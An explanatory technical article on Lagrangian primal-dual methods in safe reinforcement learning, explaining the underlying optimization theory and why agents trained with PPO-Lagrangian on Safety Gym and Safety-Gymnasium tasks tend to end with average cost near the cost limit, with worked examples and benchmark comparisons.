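# Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning agents at the cost limit

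## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost under a limit that people choose. The most common method, called the Lagrangian or primal-dual method, penalizes cost and raises or lowers the weight of that penalty during training.

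Agents trained this way often finish with an average cost close to the limit, and during training they tend to overshoot it and oscillate around it. The agents may have come to treat the limit as an amount to use up. A more mundane explanation is that the best policy the limit permits usually has a cost close to it, so any competent optimizer would reach a similar cost. Telling these explanations apart requires some detail about what the training optimizes.

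### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return, J_R, is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. The average cost, J_C, is the total cost in an episode, averaged in the same way. Both depend on π.

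Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost and a cost limit d, the problem is:

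maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The constraint applies to the average cost, J_C, so it doesn't distinguish between a policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode and one that incurs nothing in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. A designer can impose a stricter constraint by capping the probability of a very costly episode, the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each state. The benchmarks below use the plain average.

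The formula also gives no credit for staying well under the limit. If the limit is 25, two policies with the same return solve the problem equally well, even if one has an average cost of 3 and the other 24. This was deliberate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a motor's torque rating, but it is harder to accept for a count of collisions, where one fewer is still an improvement.

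### Safety Gym and the PointGoal1 task

The same paper introduced Safety Gym, the AI company OpenAI's suite of simulated robot tasks, which became the usual benchmark for these methods. It has three robots (Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, with two driven wheels; and Doggo, a quadruped) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels of clutter. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe, so 18 of the 27 environments have constraints.

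PointGoal1 is among the simplest of the 18. The Point robot has one control for turning and one for driving forward or backward, and it must reach a circular goal. Each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The floor has eight circular hazards, which the robot can drive straight through, and one vase, which it may hit without penalty. The layout changes at random with every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing a route. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the area as 3 by 3 metres, the hazards' radius as 0.2 m and the goal's as 0.3 m. The hazards therefore cover roughly a ninth of the floor.

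The reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus a bonus if it arrives. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), which rebuilds the task for faster hardware, sets the bonus at 1. A robot that starts 2 m from the goal's centre and drives to its edge collects 1.7 for the approach and 1 for the arrival. Moving away loses exactly as much reward as moving closer gains, so a detour around a hazard does not reduce the total reward for the approach. Safety and return still conflict in this task because detours take time, which leaves the robot able to reach fewer goals in its 1,000 steps.

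The cost is 1 for every step on which the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25 in all their constrained experiments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so this limit permits unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps on average. Safety Gym's designers left the choice of limit to whoever trains the agent. The rebuilt version of 2026 still uses 25.

In the rebuilt version, each observation consists of 60 numbers: 12 from the robot's own motion sensors and three rings of 16 range readings, one ring each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The observation includes neither the cost accumulated so far in the episode nor the cost limit.

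Ray and colleagues proposed ranking any agent over the cost limit below any agent within it. Between two agents within the limit, after equal amounts of training, the better one has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so a low final cost helps an agent's ranking only through its small contribution to that average. Ray and colleagues conceded that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

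Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, a software interface that lost its support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a group at Peking University, built Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*. They moved the tasks to a maintained version of the physics simulator and added two robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks for several agents at once and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. PointGoal1 is called SafetyPointGoal1 there, and Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for the task, *Goal*, lists the same eight hazards and one free vase. Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 safe-learning algorithms to run on the tasks.

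### From a fixed penalty to an adjustable price

The obvious way to make an agent avoid hazards is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

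Ray and colleagues argue that no one can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) support this argument with experiments in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks at 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task, so a designer would have to search for the right penalty again for each new robot.

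Ray and colleagues' second complaint was that a fixed penalty ignores safety during training, when the agent is still making mistakes. They also addressed the objection that constraints may only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function, since people have to write both, and a badly written cost function will permit harm that nobody intended. They answered that a cost function can also be learned from human judgments, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one job to another better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. They offered this as a conjecture and did not test it in their experiments.

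The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but lets it vary. It combines the return, the average cost and the limit in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the amount by which L falls for each additional unit of cost. Training looks for a policy that makes L large and a multiplier that makes it small. This amounts to the original problem, as can be seen by pairing each policy with the multiplier that minimizes L. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ can make L arbitrarily low. If the policy is within the limit, the minimizing λ is zero, and L is just the return. The policy with the highest minimum L is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

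No training run can compute the worst multiplier for every candidate policy, so in practice the method alternates between improving the policy a little at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier a little based on the measured cost. The method is called "primal-dual" because, in optimization theory, optimizing the policy is the primal problem and optimizing the multiplier is the dual.

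While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant and does not affect which policy is best. The policy is trained to maximize J_R − λJ_C, exactly as it would be under a fixed penalty of λ. In the standard method, the limit d affects the policy only through λ.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The standard baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and that improves a policy in small steps. One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian runs as follows.

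1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes. For the Point robot, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per batch, or 30 full episodes, and repeated the cycle until the agent had taken 10 million steps, which makes about 333 iterations.

2. The program adds up the cost of each episode and takes the mean. This is its estimate of J_C.

3. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate. The price goes up when the measured cost is over the limit and down when it is under, and it never falls below zero.

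4. It works out how good each action in the batch was. The reward advantage, A_R, estimates how much more return an action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation, and the cost advantage, A_C, does the same for cost. The program merges them into one score, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).

5. PPO makes actions with a positive score more likely and actions with a negative score less likely. To keep the step small, it stops rewarding changes once an action's probability has moved too far from its old value, by 20% in a common setting.

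The multiplier λ affects behaviour through the merged score. Suppose that cutting across the edge of a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.2. At λ = 1 the score is (0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.15, so training encourages the shortcut. At λ = 4 it is (0.5 − 0.8)/5 = −0.06, so training discourages it. With both advantages unchanged, the score changes sign at λ = 2.5.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the score from growing with the multiplier. The weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to one, so a high λ shifts weight from reward to cost without also making the policy's steps larger. The version in a recent textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), leaves out the division. SafePO and OmniSafe, both open-source libraries of safe-learning algorithms, include it.

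Implementations also differ in the order of the steps. OmniSafe's code updates the multiplier before the policy, as above, but the library's tutorial, *Lagrangian Methods*, updates the policy first. The order determines whether a new multiplier value takes effect immediately or one batch later.

The example in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of that library's documentation, supplies numbers for a single multiplier step. The limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0.001, its learning rate is 0.035, and the measured cost is 50. By the rule in step 3, the new multiplier is

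0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

The policy had been learning almost entirely from reward, but after this step cost makes up about 47% of the weight in the merged score. If the next batch had a cost of 15, the same rule would lower the multiplier by 0.35, to 0.526. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past overruns and underruns, which is why Bista likens the rule to integral control in engineering.

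SafePO, however, applies this rule through Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which here is the gap between cost and limit. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the gap. The multiplier therefore moves from 0.001 to about 0.036 instead of 0.876, and cost gets about 3.5% of the weight instead of 47%. If the measured cost stayed at 50, the multiplier would need some 25 updates to reach the value that the plain rule reaches in one. OmniSafe lets the user choose the optimizer, so two experiments with the same reported learning rate may raise the multiplier at very different speeds.

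In either version, the multiplier starts near zero and rises only after the agent exceeds the cost limit. Ray and colleagues' second criticism of fixed penalties, that they do not account for safety during training, therefore also applies to the early part of a PPO-Lagrangian run.

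## Why training drives average cost to the limit

Under PPO-Lagrangian's update rule, the multiplier stops changing only when the average cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the average cost is below the limit.

Suppose an agent has a limit of 25, an average cost of 20 and a multiplier of 0.876, the value that the plain rule reached after one step in SafePO's example. With a learning rate of 0.035, that rule lowers the multiplier by 0.035 × 5 = 0.175 per batch. If the cost stayed at 20, the multiplier would be almost zero after five batches, but the cost is unlikely to stay there. As the multiplier falls, the weight on reward in the merged score rises from 53% towards 100%, and shortcuts that had a negative score get a positive one. PPO makes them more likely, and the cost rises. Once the cost is above the limit, the multiplier grows, the same shortcuts lose their positive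 score, and the cost falls. The average cost therefore stays below the limit only while the multiplier is still falling, or once it has reached zero.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the cost limit as a setpoint, a control engineering term for a value that a system should maintain, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. Learning from reward tends to raise cost, and the multiplier counteracts this. "Setpoint" fits the update rule better than "limit" does, because the rule also responds to costs below the limit. If the limit is 25, a cost of 20 lowers the multiplier by as much as a cost of 30 raises it, except that the multiplier cannot fall below zero.

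The plain rule also constrains the cost over a whole run. Adding up K updates gives

mean of (J_C − d) over the run ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK)

with equality if the multiplier never touched zero along the way. Suppose a run of 333 updates at a learning rate of 0.035 starts with a multiplier near zero and ends with a multiplier of 1. The right-hand side is then about 0.09, so the measured cost, averaged over all the batches, was at most 25.09. Individual batches may have been far from that average. (The sum doesn't work out this way if Adam rescales the steps.)

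### Complementary slackness

Optimization theory has a compact statement of the same resting point. Let π* be the best policy that the limit permits and λ* the multiplier that belongs to it. Then

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0

This condition is called complementary slackness. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so if the Lagrange multiplier is positive at the optimum, the average cost equals the limit. If the best policy's average cost is below the limit, the multiplier is zero. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the condition as a lemma for constrained Markov decision processes in general.

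The derivation is short. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook, start from strong duality, which here means that the largest value of L at the multiplier λ* equals the best permitted return. It follows that

J_R(π*) = max over π of L(π, λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = J_R(π*) − λ*(J_C(π*) − d) ≥ J_R(π*)

The last step holds because λ* is not negative and the cost of π* is not over the limit. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so every inequality in it must be an equality, and the term with λ* must be zero.

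The multiplier λ* can be read as the extra return that one more unit of allowed cost would bring. If the best permitted policy stays below the cost limit, raising the limit would not increase return, so λ* is zero. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that if some policy stays δ units under the limit, λ* is at most the return that policy gives up relative to the best permitted one, divided by δ. This bound keeps λ* small when a policy well below the limit gives up little return.

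### A choice between two routes

In a simple example, an agent chooses in each episode between a shortcut, with reward 10 and cost 40, and a detour, with reward 6 and cost 0. The limit on average cost is 25. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, its average cost is 40p and its average return is 6 + 4p. Return increases with p, so the best policy takes the shortcut as often as the limit allows. That gives p = 25/40 = 0.625, an average return of 8.5 and an average cost of exactly 25, although no single episode has a cost of 25, since five in eight have a cost of 40 and the rest have none.

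With a multiplier of λ, the penalized return is 10 − 40λ for the shortcut and 6 for the detour, and the two are equal at λ* = 4/40 = 0.1. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 would raise the best return from 8.5 to 8.6, which is also 0.1 per unit of cost. The upper bound on λ* is 0.1 as well, because the detour's cost is 25 units under the limit and its return is 2.5 below the best, and 2.5/25 = 0.1.

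| Multiplier λ | Best policy at that price | Its average cost | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always the shortcut | 40 | 10 |
| 0.05 | always the shortcut | 40 | 9.25 |
| 0.099 | always the shortcut | 40 | 8.515 |
| 0.1 | any mixture | anything from 0 to 40 | 8.5 |
| 0.101 | always the detour | 0 | 8.525 |
| 0.2 | always the detour | 0 | 11 |

At λ = 0.1, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so the correct multiplier alone doesn't determine the cost. The limit determines it through the updates to λ. The multiplier rises if the agent takes the shortcut more than 62.5% of the time and falls if the agent takes it less often. It stays constant only when the mixture has a cost of 25. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays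 at random, but only random play gives the opponent no reason to change.

If the limit is above 40, say 50, the agent can take the shortcut every time, for a return of 10 and a cost of 40. The limit is then slack by 10 units, so λ* is zero and nothing in the training pushes the cost up to 50.

### What the zero duality gap guarantees

In the table, the lowest value in the last column is 8.5, which is also the best return that the limit permits. The difference between these two numbers is the duality gap, and here it is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that it is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, on two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must stay strictly under the limit. (A limit of zero fails the second condition when costs cannot be negative.)

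The return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a duality gap. The proof that there is none here uses the return-cost frontier, the highest return at each level of average cost. Suppose one policy is the best for a limit of 10 and another is the best for a limit of 40. An agent that flips a coin before each episode to choose between them has an average cost of at most 25 and a return halfway between their returns. The best return at 25 must be at least that high, so the frontier never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points. A straight line can then touch the frontier at the limit without crossing it, and the slope of that line is λ*. A single policy without memory can replace the coin flip, because it can visit the same states and take the same actions equally often.

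In experiments with fixed penalties, Spoor and colleagues measured the frontier on HopperVelocity, in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for going too fast. The frontier they found is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond. Under this theorem, the true frontier cannot have that shape, because a mixture of policies from both sides of the flat stretch would do better than the policies on it. The measured curve probably reflects the policies PPO found at each penalty, along with noise from run to run.

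Paternain and colleagues extended the theorem to neural networks. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error of ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step gives to the next step's rewards. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. They add that most networks in use don't meet this condition, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. At a fork in the road, such a distribution cannot put 62.5% of its probability on a sharp left, 37.5% on a sharp right and nothing in between.

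The theorem also depends on a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which those probabilities are known only to lie within a range and the policy must do well under the worst of them. The duality gap is positive in that case and disappears when the range shrinks to a point.

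The theorem concerns the best achievable value and does not determine which policy training will produce. Paternain and colleagues prove a convergence result for an algorithm that nearly solves the policy problem for each multiplier before adjusting it. After enough updates, the highest value of L at the current multiplier comes close to the optimum. But in the two-route example, that value is within 0.3% of 8.5 at multipliers of both 0.099 and 0.101, while the best policy has a cost of 40 at 0.099 and 0 at 0.101. An algorithm can therefore converge in this sense while the cost of its current policy is far from the limit of 25.

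In their experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter bridge was unsafe, and the constraint required the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. When the program computed the best path exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When it took only one policy-gradient step per value, which is closer to what PPO-Lagrangian does, the gap shrank more slowly, and they expected it to settle near zero. In both versions the agent learned to use the safe bridge.

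### Policies that no fixed price picks out

The tie at λ* can make a fixed penalty useless. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that patrols three rooms. From the middle room it can go to either side room, and from a side room it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room, and its goal is to spend as much time as possible in the middle. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin flip at every step, which divides the time equally among the three rooms.

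Replacing the two requirements with fixed bonuses for time in the side rooms would not single out the policy the designer wants, whatever the bonuses. If a step in the middle room earns 1 and both bonuses are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in the middle, so the side rooms cannot both get their third. If either bonus is above 1, the best policy enters the side room with the larger bonus and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward does not favor the one the designer wants.

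Such cases are probably common, because constrained problems often require a random policy, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that is deterministic. When randomness is required, the correct Lagrange multiplier must make the random policy tie with at least one deterministic policy. Avoiding randomness can greatly reduce reward. In the two-route example, the detour is the only deterministic policy that respects the limit, and it gives up 2.5 of the possible 8.5. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example in which the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

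Adjusting the multiplier helps, though in a limited sense. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the agent always follows a best policy for the current multiplier, and the multiplier keeps changing, then its behaviour over time satisfies the constraints with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's learning rate. But the policy at any single iteration may be far from optimal. In their simulation of the patrol, the probability of staying in one side room jumped between 0 and 1 and never settled at a half, while the time in that room averaged exactly a third. They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training, so that the agent continues to switch between behaviours when in use.

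Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make a similar complaint about the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods. These typically apply to a random mixture of all the checkpoints in a run, whereas practitioners deploy the last one. Their example is a choice between two actions, much like the two routes, where the best policy chooses the first action 30% of the time. The standard method swings around that policy without settling. Adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably, resolves the tie between policies. In the two-route example, with a bonus weight of 1 and a Lagrange multiplier of about 0.087, the only best policy takes the shortcut 62.5% of the time.

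It is less clear how much this matters for a task like PointGoal1. The two-route agent makes one decision, whereas the Point robot meets thousands of possible shortcuts in changing layouts, each with its own ratio of reward gained to cost incurred. The robot should take the shortcuts whose ratio is higher than the Lagrange multiplier. Lowering the multiplier slightly adds a few more shortcuts, so the average cost rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 40. A fixed multiplier can then come close to determining the average cost.

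Spoor and colleagues used their runs at 25 fixed penalties to estimate which penalty would give a cost of 25 on each task, then trained ten new agents with it. The average cost was 25.48 on PointGoal1, but only 4.75 on PointCircle1, which rewards the robot for driving in a circle while it stays within boundaries. They attribute the miss to smoothing in their estimate of the frontier. It may also have contributed that cost seems to have made little difference to return over that range. An adaptive multiplier on PointCircle1 reached a cost of 23.37 with a return of 46.10, compared with 45.16 for the fixed penalty.

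### When cost should settle away from the limit

The argument that cost ends at the limit assumes that the limit binds, some policy can meet it, the agent learns the task, and the multiplier has time to settle. If any of these assumptions fails, the final cost can differ from the limit.

A slack limit is harmless because the agent can do the best it can without regard to cost and still stay under the limit, as with the two routes and a limit of 50. Examples are rare in the common benchmarks. Across the eight tasks that Spoor and colleagues measured, allowing more cost consistently increased the return, apart from small stretches on two tasks that may be smoothing artefacts.

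An unreachable limit has the opposite effect. Suppose the detour had a cost of 5 and the limit were 3. Every batch would exceed the limit by at least 2, so at a learning rate of 0.035 the multiplier would grow by at least 0.07 per update. After 333 updates it would be above 23, and reward would have about 4% of the weight in the merged score. The agent would take the detour every time, with a final cost of 5, and the multiplier would keep rising. In the theory of Paternain and colleagues, the multiplier of an infeasible problem is infinite. A limit can also be unreachable for a particular network even though a better one could meet it.

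A third possibility is that the agent never learns the task. A robot that hardly moves collects little cost, so its low average isn't evidence of how it weighs reward against safety. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot must run without going too fast, the fixed penalty that Spoor and colleagues chose for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 0.52 and a return of −2,602. Agents with adaptive multipliers had returns above 3,300 at the same limit. The standard deviation across the ten fixed-penalty runs was 6,697, so a few runs with extremely low returns probably account for the negative mean. An adaptive multiplier gives some protection because it falls to zero while the cost is under the limit, which lets the agent learn from reward alone, but the cost stays low if the agent still learns nothing.

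Finally, the multiplier may not have converged when training stops. With SafePO's settings, Adam moves it by roughly 0.035 per update, so a climb from zero to 2.5 takes about 70 updates, a fifth of a 333-update run. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier can drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimizes the policy. The measured cost then moves off the limit, which changes the multiplier again. If the two keep oscillating, the final cost depends on where in the cycle the run ends.

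Even an agent at the exact optimum won't have a measured cost of exactly 25 in every batch. For the two-route agent, the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of about 19. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes for the Point robot. The mean cost of a batch that size has a standard error of about 3.5, so a measured cost of 22 or 28 would not be unusual.

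## Where final costs land in the benchmarks

In theory, average cost should end at the limit if the limit binds and training has had time to settle. Four benchmarks published between 2023 and 2026 report 88 final costs for PPO-Lagrangian, each an average over several runs. Of these, 46 are within 20% of the limit, 33 are further below it and 9 are further above it. Costs outside that 20% range have several causes, including tasks the agents never learned and limits that hardly restrict the agents' behavior.

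### Safety Gym's scores

Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. They did three runs per task, each with a different random seed, training the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

They scored each run relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, on the same task. The scores for return and cost rate are simple ratios. The violation score is

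max(0, J_C − 25) / (PPO's J_C − 25)

Averaged over the 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.24 for return, 0.026 for violation and 0.245 for cost rate. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, scored 0.784 for return, 0.593 for violation and 0.646 for cost rate. CPO achieved its higher return by exceeding the cost limit. Its excess cost was 59% of PPO's, compared with less than 3% for PPO-Lagrangian.

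The violation score counts only cost above the limit. Agents with costs of 5 and 25 both score zero, so the average scores don't show how far below the limit agents stayed. The learning curves do, because they plot average cost with a dashed line at the limit.

Agents that end exactly at the limit would score about 0.026. Suppose an agent's true average cost is 25 and its measured cost varies around that with a standard deviation of 3.5, as in the two-route example. If every measurement below 25 counts as zero excess, the mean excess is about 1.4. If PPO's cost on the task were 75, the violation score would be 1.4/(75 − 25) = 0.028. But agents that stayed far below the limit on most tasks and exceeded it on a few could get the same average.

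PPO-Lagrangian's overall return score is low partly because its Doggo agents learned nothing useful. It scored 0.348 on the six Point tasks, 0.373 on the six Car tasks and 0.0 on the six Doggo tasks. Without Doggo, its overall return would be 0.36. Ordinary PPO did learn to walk with the Doggo robot, so the difficulty was learning to walk under a constraint. The Doggo agents' violation score was still close to the overall average, at 0.021.

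### Failed learners and careful learners in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues reported final cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value below 1 means the agent left some of its allowance unused. Across 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost ranged from 0 to 2.56 times the limit. Of the 26 final costs, six were within 20% of the limit, six were more than 20% above it, and 14 were more than 20% below it.

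The low costs need to be read together with the return. In this selection of PPO-Lagrangian's results, a return of 1 equals that of ordinary PPO:

| Task | Return | Cost as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RacecarPush1 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| AntVelocity | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| DoggoCircle1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| AntCircle1 | 0.79 | 2.56 |
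| RacecarButton1 | −0.01 | 1.94 |

PPO-Lagrangian's agents failed to learn DoggoGoal1 and RacecarPush1, since CPO showed that much higher returns were possible within the cost limit. CPO reached a return of 0.30 on DoggoGoal1 with a cost of half the limit, and 0.94 on RacecarPush1 with a cost of 0.13 times the limit. These results help to rule out the possibility that PPO-Lagrangian's returns were low compared with PPO's simply because PPO ignores cost. Of the 14 agents whose costs were more than 20% below the limit, six had a return under 0.15, and most of these six look like failures to learn the task.

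On the other eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian learned something and still stayed well under the cost limit. On CarGoal1, it had a return of 0.43 at 0.39 times the limit, while RCPO, another adaptive-multiplier method, had 0.55 at 0.86 times the limit. A longer or better-tuned PPO-Lagrangian run could presumably have moved toward RCPO's higher return and cost. Four of the eight were velocity tasks, where there was less to gain from using more of the limit. On AntVelocity, the best return of any algorithm within the limit was 0.55, at up to 0.94 times the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian had 0.54 at 0.22 times the limit.

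This is because occasional speeding gains little in the velocity tasks. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, a cost limit of 25 allows speeding on 25 of 1,000 steps. A robot that ran at twice the permitted speed on those steps and exactly at the permitted speed on the rest would cover only 2.5% more ground. The limit on average cost does bind, but loosening it within this range adds very little return. The large gains come from speeding nearly all the time, as PPO does. On these six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less return.

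Ji and colleagues also ran PPO-Lagrangian in two implementations, their own SafePO and OpenAI's original code, on ten tasks. These results average ten evaluation runs over three seeds, so some disagreement is expected, but the gaps are large enough that a single final cost may depend as much on the code as on the algorithm. On HalfCheetahVelocity the final cost was 0.04 times the limit with SafePO and 0.93 with OpenAI's code. On Walker2dVelocity it was 0.20 and 0.81, with nearly the same return (0.44 and 0.47). On PointGoal1, SafePO's agents had a higher cost than OpenAI's (1.50 times the limit, compared with 0.77) and a lower return (0.47, compared with 0.66).

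### Eight tasks at two limits

Spoor and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that cost ends at the limit. They trained ten seeds for 35 million steps on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, at two cost limits per task, and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. They either fixed the multiplier at a value chosen for that limit from their frontier estimates, updated it by gradient as in standard PPO-Lagrangian, with a learning rate of 0.035, or adjusted it with PI control, which responds to both current and accumulated excess cost.

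| Task | Limits | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 / 25 | 3.91 / 4.75 | 9.61 / 19.94 | 4.10 / 23.37 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 / 25 | 8.49 / 25.48 | 9.06 / 25.52 | 27.47 / 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 10 / 25 | 11.39 / 14.11 | 7.78 / 26.73 | 15.56 / 24.85 |
| PointPush1 | 10 / 25 | 11.88 / 28.05 | 8.88 / 25.35 | 10.68 / 20.36 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 / 400 | 6.31 / 428.91 | 24.54 / 357.75 | 26.56 / 347.49 |
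| Walker2dVelocity | 25 / 400 | 2.96 / 410.22 | 22.64 / 381.70 | 29.82 / 417.78 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 25 / 400 | 4.82 / 283.79 | 22.26 / 315.36 | 16.76 / 386.97 |
| AntVelocity | 25 / 400 | 0.52 / 506.27 | 27.75 / 323.48 | 18.60 / 376.74 |

With the gradient update, all 16 average costs fell between 0.78 and 1.11 times the limit, even though the limits differed by a factor of 40. With fixed multipliers, average costs ranged from 0.02 to 1.27 times the limit. Both methods used the same robots, rewards and policy algorithm, so the difference comes from the gradient update's feedback. A fixed multiplier cannot correct a cost that settles above or below the limit.

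PI control also uses feedback, yet its costs ranged from 0.41 to 2.75 times the limit. The worst result was a cost of 27.47 on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10. The controller probably adjusted the multiplier too slowly. Spoor and colleagues set the gain on accumulated excess to 0.0001. At that gain, an excess of 20 in every batch raises the multiplier by 0.002 per update, or 3.5 over a run of 1,750 updates. The multiplier started at 1.0, and they estimated the right value for this task and limit at 4.67, so it may still have been rising when training stopped. The plain gradient rule, which uses 0.035 instead of 0.0001, would raise the multiplier by 3.5 in five updates. Spoor and colleagues tested only this one configuration of the controller, so these results are weak evidence about PI control in general.

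On PointGoal1, the PI agents learned a trade-off between return and cost similar to that of the gradient-updated agents. Under a cost limit of 10, their return was 22.34 at a cost of 27.47, compared with 22.83 at 25.52 for the gradient-updated agents under a limit of 25.

Final costs also varied between the ten seeds behind each average, much more on some tasks than on others. At a limit of 25, the standard deviation of the gradient-updated agents' cost between seeds was 0.56 on PointGoal1 and 15.09 on HalfCheetahVelocity, where the mean was 22.26. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, about 43% of the HalfCheetahVelocity runs would have ended above the limit even though the average was below it. At a limit of 400, the standard deviation on HalfCheetahVelocity was 190.69.

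On PointGoal1, all three methods had average costs above the limit of 25, two of them by about half a unit, so Spoor and colleagues named no best method. Pass-or-fail comparisons are awkward for methods that steer cost towards the limit, because small errors decide whether the result counts as safe.

The measurement also somewhat favors the adaptive methods. It averages cost over the last 5% of training, which covers about 87 policy updates, so the average can be at the limit even when individual checkpoints are well above or below it.

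### Tests of the final policy

Two benchmarks from June 2026 avoid that problem because they evaluate the final policy. For *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) reran OmniSafe's algorithms on 22 Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a cost limit of 25. They trained five agents per task and tested each for 1,000 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was between 20 and 30 on 18 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were HalfCheetahVelocity at 17.3, CarCircle2 at 38.2, CarButton1 at 41.3 and CarButton2 at 52.7.

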